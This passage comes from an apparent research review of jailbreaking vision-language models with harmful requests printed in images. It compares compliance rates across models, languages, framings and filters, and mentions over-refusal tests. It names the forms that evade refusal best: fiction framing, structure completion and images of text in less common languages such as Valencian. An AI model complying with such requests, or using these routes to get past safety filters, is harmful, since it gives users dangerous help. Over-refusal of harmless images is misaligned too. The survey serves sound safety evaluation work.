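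Compliance with harmful typed questions fell by 15 points from Qwen2-VL to Qwen2.5-VL, while compliance with printed phrases fell by only 1 point. In the next release, they fell by a further 22 and 11 points, respectively. Better safety with typed text therefore carried over to printed phrases late and only partly. Compliance with pictures without text hardly changed, but it was low from the start.

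This differs from VISAFE-EVAL, where refusal rose more for images than for typed requests between Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. The models already refused most of VISAFE-EVAL's typed requests, which left little room for improvement. Its images also state a complete harmful request. A mild question about a short phrase is more ambiguous, and refusal training on explicit requests may not carry over to it. Progress on one kind of image request therefore does not reliably predict progress on the other.

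Shi and colleagues also found that larger Qwen models complied less often. Across all the material, Qwen2.5-VL's compliance fell from 55% at 3 billion parameters to 38% at 7 billion. The 72B version complied with 18.8% of printed phrases, compared with an average of 42.4% for the smaller versions. The 32B version of Qwen3-VL complied with 18.6%, compared with an average of 31.5% for its smaller versions.

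These comparisons are approximate. The larger models' rates on each type of image are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a sample of 500 items instead of the full 16,480. Random sampling alone cannot explain falls of 24 and 13 points, but a different mix of topics in the sample could contribute. Larger size also reduced compliance less when a picture accompanied the phrase. Qwen3-VL-32B complied with 33.6% of these requests, just below the smaller versions' average of 35.6%.

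The two larger models have almost the same rate for printed phrases, although they come from different releases. A large older model and a smaller newer one can apparently reach the same rate. If so, comparing an old small model with a new large one will overstate the effect of the release.

### Languages as a test of reading skill

Testing a model in several languages is another way to vary reading skill while keeping the model the same, because it reads some languages better than others. With harmful images, Qwen2-VL complied 43.6% of the time in English and Chinese and 35.9% in the other eight languages. Shi and colleagues attribute this pattern to better understanding of images in English and Chinese. In one of their examples, a model answered a request about malware in English but misread the Arabic version and gave a harmless, unrelated reply.

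When the harmful questions were typed, the order reversed, and Qwen2-VL complied slightly less often in English and Chinese (67.8%) than in the other languages (70.3%). Developers have more safety data in the major languages, so refusal may be weaker in the rest. If so, the model's poor reading of those other languages could hide this weakness when the words are in an image.

The pattern in later releases fits that explanation. Qwen2.5-VL complied with about 37% of harmful images, with almost no difference between English and Chinese and the other languages. Qwen3-VL complied with 26.4% in English and Chinese and 29.8% in the others. Over the same period, Alibaba extended its models' text recognition from 10 to 39 languages besides English and Chinese, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives accuracy above 70% on 32 of the 39.

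This is some of the better evidence for the delivery hypothesis, at least among models that read a language poorly. The protection that came from misreading seems to have disappeared as reading improved. But overall safety improved too, so compliance in the other eight languages was lower with Qwen3-VL than with Qwen2-VL. The rates also combine all three types of image. The researchers translated the typed questions along with the phrases, so weak understanding of typed Arabic or Finnish could explain part of the pattern.

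### What developers disclose about safety training

Additional safety training with images could explain why newer releases refuse more often, but developers' reports give few details. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes about 2 million examples for instruction training, half of them text only and half with images or video. The examples include "security-related queries", which may mean safety queries, since Chinese uses the same word for security and safety. A later stage trained the model on human preferences, using both text-only examples and examples that combined text with images.

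For Qwen3-VL, Alibaba used about 1.2 million examples, two-thirds of them with images or video. It then rewarded the model for following instructions and for giving helpful, accurate answers in a suitable style. For both releases, it removed examples that could lead to harmful output. Such filtering keeps a model from learning to imitate harmful answers but doesn't teach it to decline a request. Neither report describes training the model to refuse harmful requests printed in images.

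The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes training lightweight versions on a stronger model's outputs, using only text. If those outputs included refusals, a small model could have learned to refuse typed requests without learning to refuse requests shown as images, as the 2B version's results suggest. But the report does not limit this step to the 2B version, so this training doesn't explain why the 8B version did so much better.

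Undisclosed safety data remains a plausible cause. Pan and colleagues closed most of the gap in MiniCPM-o 2.6 by retraining it on safety examples with images. A developer could make a similar change between releases without mentioning it in a technical report, and the result would look like an effect of better reading.

Google discloses more about testing than about training data. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the safety measures used in training and how Google evaluated the model's new ability to process images. For the next release, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* states that Google tested text and image input with safety filters off and found minimal policy violations at every size. It also reports major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, with few unjustified refusals.

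The report gives no violation rates and does not separate images of text from other images. Gemma 4 31B's 99.5% refusal rate in VISAFE-EVAL is consistent with Google's account. But it also refused 32% of harmless questions when the image contained a harmful request, so it refused too much in at least one unusual situation.

Reading improved along with reported safety. On questions about infographics, Gemma 3 27B scored 70.6% and Gemma 4 31B scored 92.0%. The equivalence hypothesis predicts that models that read better will refuse harmful requests in images more reliably, but Google also changed the training between the two releases. Separating the two causes would require testing versions of the same model, with and without the added safety data, on the same printed requests.

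## Proprietary assistants compared with open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without filters. A proprietary assistant is available only through its developer's product or a hosted interface, where the company can screen requests and answers. Evidence is mixed on whether proprietary assistants are harder to exploit through images, as this screening would suggest. In the largest comparison, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have the lowest compliance rates, but several other proprietary models comply as often as small open-weight ones.

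### Compliance rates by developer

Wang and colleagues tested eight models through official interfaces and eight that they ran from public weights, using MMJailBench's prompts. The table gives average compliance rates, as percentages, across nine areas of harm, combining typed requests with requests shown as images.

| Reached through an interface | Compliance | Run from public weights | Compliance |
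|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.2 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.0 | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 40.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5 | InternVL3-8B | 49.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.8 | Ministral 3 8B | 51.6 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 42.6 | Step3-VL-10B | 53.4 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 47.8 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 62.0 | Gemma 3 12B | 66.9 |
| GLM-4.6V | 78.4 | GLM-4.1V-9B | 72.2 |
| Average | 38.5 | Average | 51.6 |

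The interface group's average is 13 points lower than the open-weight group's, but rates span 76 points within the interface group and 52 within the open-weight group. If each group is treated as a sample of eight, the 95% interval for the difference (open-weight minus interface) runs from about −10 to +36 points. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 account for most of the difference. The other six interface models average 49.5%, close to the open-weight average.

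The grouping is also debatable. The study's label for the first group, "proprietary-access", refers to how the researchers accessed the models, but Moonshot and Z.ai have published weights for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.6V. Moving those two to the open-weight group changes the averages to 32% and 53% and widens the difference from 13 to 20 points. Size also complicates the comparison, because most of the models in the right-hand columns have only 7 to 12 billion parameters.

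Google, Z.ai and Alibaba each have a model in both groups, so the groups can be compared within each developer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied 36 percentage points less often than its Gemma 3 12B. Z.ai's GLM-4.6V complied 6 points more often than its GLM-4.1V-9B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus complied 42 points more often than its Qwen3-VL-8B. Whether a model is accessed through an interface therefore has no consistent relationship with safety, even between models from the same developer.

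In MMJailBench, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus complied more often than the 8B Qwen3-VL model in all nine areas of harm and with all six framings. The difference was largest when the prompts presented the request as fiction, at 83% compared with 14%. This is surprising because larger Qwen3-VL models refused plain requests at least as often as the 8B version in VISAFE-EVAL. Capability may explain part of the difference, since a stronger model may follow an elaborate framing more faithfully and write an answer useful enough to count as compliance. But it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 complied with only 0.4% of the same fictional prompts. Alibaba may also have trained the two Qwen models differently. Wang and colleagues cite the same technical report for both and do not explain how the models are related.

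### Low compliance and a small gap are different things

Low compliance limits how large the gap between typed and pictured requests can be, although a small gap does not imply low compliance, as GLM-4.6V shows. The two rates cannot differ by more than twice their average. GPT-5 complied with about 2.1% of all prompts, so its gap could not exceed 4.2 points. The reported gap of 3.6 points is small in percentage points, but it means that GPT-5 complied about twelve times as often with one form (about 3.9% of requests, or roughly 320 answers) as with the other (about 0.3%, or roughly 26). Wang and colleagues do not report which form had the higher rate.

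A model with a low average compliance rate can also comply much more often under one framing than under others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 32% of prompts that asked it to complete a predefined structure, but with no more than 10% under any of the other five framings. GPT-5 also complied most often when asked to complete a predefined structure, at 8.8%.

### What a hosted product adds

The filter on GPT-4V screened text extracted from images. A newer approach uses a second model that processes images directly. In OpenAI's image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, a safety model checks all text and image input, then the finished picture, and blocks either if it breaks policy. The same arrangement could work for a chat assistant. For the chat model GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI added a safeguard outside the model to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users.

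The effect of such filters on the compliance rate is

product's compliance rate = model's compliance rate × (1 − B),

where B is the share of the model's harmful answers that the filters would stop. B depends on overlap as well as accuracy. A filter that catches only requests the model would have refused anyway adds nothing.

Filters can also create a gap between image and text compliance that the model itself does not have. Suppose a model complies with 10% of requests in either form. Of the requests it would comply with, an input filter blocks 90% of the typed ones but only 60% of the pictured ones, because it misses some of the text in images. The product then complies with 1% of typed requests and 4% of pictured ones. A filter on the model's answers should treat the two forms more evenly, since the model answers in text either way.

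Studies of the same model may test different things, because safeguards can vary with how the model is accessed. Balakrishnan and colleagues turned off the hosting service's guardrails for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their font-size experiment, so their rates reflect the models more than the products. MMJailBench used official interfaces, so its rates include the effect of any filters there. Neither study measured compliance in the consumer apps, which can have safeguards that developer interfaces lack.

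### Developers' own tests of image input

OpenAI has tested image input in a similar way across several releases. It gives the model disallowed requests that combine text and images, and scores it by the share of answers that are not unsafe under OpenAI's policies. Refusals and harmless answers can count as safe, including answers that are safe only because the model misread the request. The test does not score requests printed in images separately.

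Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a third-party leaderboard, lists scores for four models. Averaged over six categories, unsafe answers fell from 2.8% for GPT-4o to 0.8% for the main version of GPT-5, and from 3.0% to 1.2% between two reasoning models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. From GPT-4o to the main version of GPT-5, unsafe answers about illicit activity fell from 5.4% to 1.4%, but those involving hate rose slightly, from 1.1% to 1.4%. These figures are a secondhand copy of a developer's results, and the rates were already low before GPT-5.

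OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, generally did better on the image test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower on hate, but the drop was not statistically significant. Combining these results into one series from GPT-4o to GPT-6 would be misleading because OpenAI changes its policies, test sets and graders over time. OpenAI also cautions against comparing scores from different cards.

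According to the card, OpenAI ran its main safety tests and its jailbreak tests without production safeguards, to check the model's own behaviour. It is unclear from the card's description whether the image test was run the same way. Google also tested Gemma 4 with safety filters off, but an open-weight model isn't tied to a fixed product, so what users get is mostly the model's own behaviour.

### The same prompts, one generation later

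An independent study, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), avoids the problem of changing test sets by giving the same 726 prompts to four models and later to four newer or larger models from the same developers. Twenty-six professional red teamers, people who look for ways to make a model misbehave, wrote the prompts as 363 pairs, each with one version that included an image and an equivalent version in typed text only. Human annotators rated the answers without knowing which model had written them.

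The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced harmful content, first for the earlier model and then for the later one. The last column gives the rate with an image minus the typed rate, in percentage points.

| Models | Typed only | With an image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 30 → 26 | 9 → 27 | −21 → +1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 12 → 20 | 5 → 19 | −7 → −1 |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 63 → 60 | 61 → 50 | −2 → −10 |
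| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 31 → 33 | 47 → 35 | +16 → +2 |

The average absolute difference shrank from 11.5 points to 3.5. For GPT and Claude, it shrank because prompts with images succeeded more often, so a smaller gap does not necessarily mean the models are safer.

These changes cannot be attributed to words in images. Only 89 of the 363 image prompts had text embedded in the picture, while 211 paired a harmless picture with harmful typed text. GPT's rise of 18 points amounts to about 65 prompts, and anywhere from none to all of them could have been among the 89 with embedded text.

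The first-round figures are also uncertain. The table uses the study's full results by model, but the study's main text gives different rates for the same round, including 4% instead of 30% for GPT-4o with typed prompts. If the lower figure were right, GPT-4o's rates would be almost the same for both forms, and GPT-5 would be worse than GPT-4o on both. The annotators also changed between rounds, from a group of 17 to one of 12. Stricter annotators could have raised the later rates, but that would not easily explain why the rates for GPT and Claude rose while Pixtral's fell.

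GPT-5's 27% in Ford and colleagues' study looks incompatible with its 2% in MMJailBench. Much of the difference may come from the threshold, because Ford and colleagues counted any harmful content, while MMJailBench counted only actionable help. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright much less often than their predecessors. OpenAI's move from refusals towards safe, limited answers would produce that pattern, and annotators might rate some of those answers as mildly harmful when they would have rated a flat refusal as harmless. The rise could therefore include many minor lapses as well as serious ones.

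### Newer assistants on older image tests

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a later group of assistants in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*. Developers had also updated or replaced these assistants by December 2026. The report gives no separate result for text in images, but its test on all 5,040 prompts in MM-SafetyBench sets an upper limit. Two-thirds of the prompts have printed text in the image, so even if every unsafe answer came from them, their unsafe rate would be at most 1.5 times the overall rate.

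The table gives unsafe rates as percentages. The last column covers VLJailbreakBench, a set of image-and-text prompts that other models refined to get past refusals.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench, all images | Upper limit for images with text | VLJailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.6 | 14.4 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.1 | 15.1 | 39.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 14.7 | 22.0 | 54.4 |
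| Doubao 1.8 | 21.3 | 31.9 | 58.3 |

Even the highest limit, 32%, is far below the 72% that LLaVA-1.5 7B reached with printed phrases in 2023. Some of the drop may come from scoring. Ma and colleagues used Qwen3Guard, a general safety classifier that may flag professional advice less often than the 2023 judge did.

The ranking again follows the developer more than the type of access. Qwen3-VL, whose weights Alibaba has published, did almost exactly as well as Gemini 3 Pro on both tests. Of the models with low rates on MM-SafetyBench, only GPT-5.2 also had low rates on the refined prompts. By 2026 MM-SafetyBench was more than two years old, and developers could have trained on similar material.

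All five assistants scored much better against attacks with images than against text-only ones. GPT-5.2 gave safe answers to 97% of the attacks with images and 54% of the text-only attacks. The two tests used different attacks, so this gap doesn't show that images make attacks weaker. Ma and colleagues also left out image attacks that query a model repeatedly, because creating the images took too long.

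### Do cautious models also refuse harmless text?

A model could achieve a low compliance rate by refusing every image that contains text. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tested for this by asking 18 models, none of them from Anthropic, to describe images of text. Half of the 2,400 original images showed a harmful instruction, and half showed a harmless version with a similar structure. Refusal rates are in per cent.

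| Model | Harmless text | Harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.2 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.1 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.5 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.1 | 7.6 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 41.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.7 | 70.3 |

Only Llama 4 Scout refused more than 2% of the harmless images in DUAL-Bench. GPT-5 refused none, so its low compliance in MMJailBench does not come from a general tendency to refuse images containing text. However, DUAL-Bench is an easy test of excessive caution because it has no borderline requests like those that some models refused in the blank-image tests.

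Results for the images of harmful text are harder to interpret, because the user asked only for a description, and a model can repeat text the user already has without acting on it. GPT-5 and Pixtral 12B each refused 2.8% of these images, yet in Ford and colleagues' study harmful content appeared in 27% of GPT-5's answers and 62% of Pixtral's. A model's willingness to describe harmful text is therefore a poor guide to whether it will help with it.

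The large fall from 70% for GPT-4.1 to 3% for GPT-5 suggests that OpenAI changed how its models handle such text, perhaps by training them to consider the task and not just the words. Ren and colleagues would have preferred a description with a warning, which GPT-5 gave for only 2.2% of the harmful images. GPT-5 nano gave one most often, for 12.9%. That is close to its refusal rate of 14.5%, and the two labels came from separate judgments of the same answers, so many of its "refusals" may have been partial answers with a warning.

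### A proprietary model with a large gap in other languages

Most of these tests used English, which can make a proprietary model look more consistent than it is. In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) translated harmful requests into six other languages and sent them to three models, either typed or as an image of one line of black text on white. The image came with no typed instruction. They drew three samples of 140 requests and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. Each cell gives the average compliance rate in per cent, first for typed requests and then for images.

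| Language | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 → 5 | 11 → 4 | 2 → 3 |
| Spanish | 1 → 10 | 2 → 4 | 1 → 2 |
| French | 1 → 13 | 4 → 8 | 1 → 4 |
| German | 2 → 19 | 5 → 5 | 4 → 7 |
| Czech | 1 → 15 | 4 → 19 | 2 → 22 |
| Slovenian | 2 → 21 | 5 → 22 | 9 → 29 |
| Valencian | 1 → 32 | 3 → 6 | 5 → 16 |
| Average | 1 → 16 | 5 → 10 | 3 → 12 |

GPT-4.1 mini, the only proprietary model, had the lowest average compliance with typed requests and the highest with images. Its compliance was 15 points higher with images than with text, compared with 5 points for Llama 4 Scout and 8 for Qwen2-VL-72B. An English-only study would have found little difference between images and text for GPT-4.1 mini (+4 points) or Qwen (+1), and lower compliance with images for Llama (−7).

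Reading skill probably explains little of GPT-4.1 mini's pattern. Spanish and Valencian are closely related and use nearly the same letters, but the gap was 9 points in Spanish and 31 in Valencian. The model must have read much of the Valencian text to give harmful answers to a third of the requests. It also refused 83% of those requests when they were typed, so it could recognise the harm in Valencian. Its refusal training seems to have carried over from typed text to images less well in Valencian than in Spanish, as the delivery hypothesis predicts for a model that reads both.

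Translation errors are another possible cause, though they matter less than the lack of a blank-image control. The researchers machine-translated the Valencian requests from the Spanish ones, which were themselves machine translations, and checked only part of the material. But errors would have affected typed and image requests alike, so they cannot easily explain why compliance was so much higher only for the image version.

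Derner and Batistič recommend extracting the text from images so that ordinary moderation tools can screen it. The results suggest that a host could reduce GPT-4.1 mini's compliance just by transcribing these images accurately and giving the model the text as a typed message. Compliance should then fall towards the 1% or 2% that the model showed with typed requests in every language.
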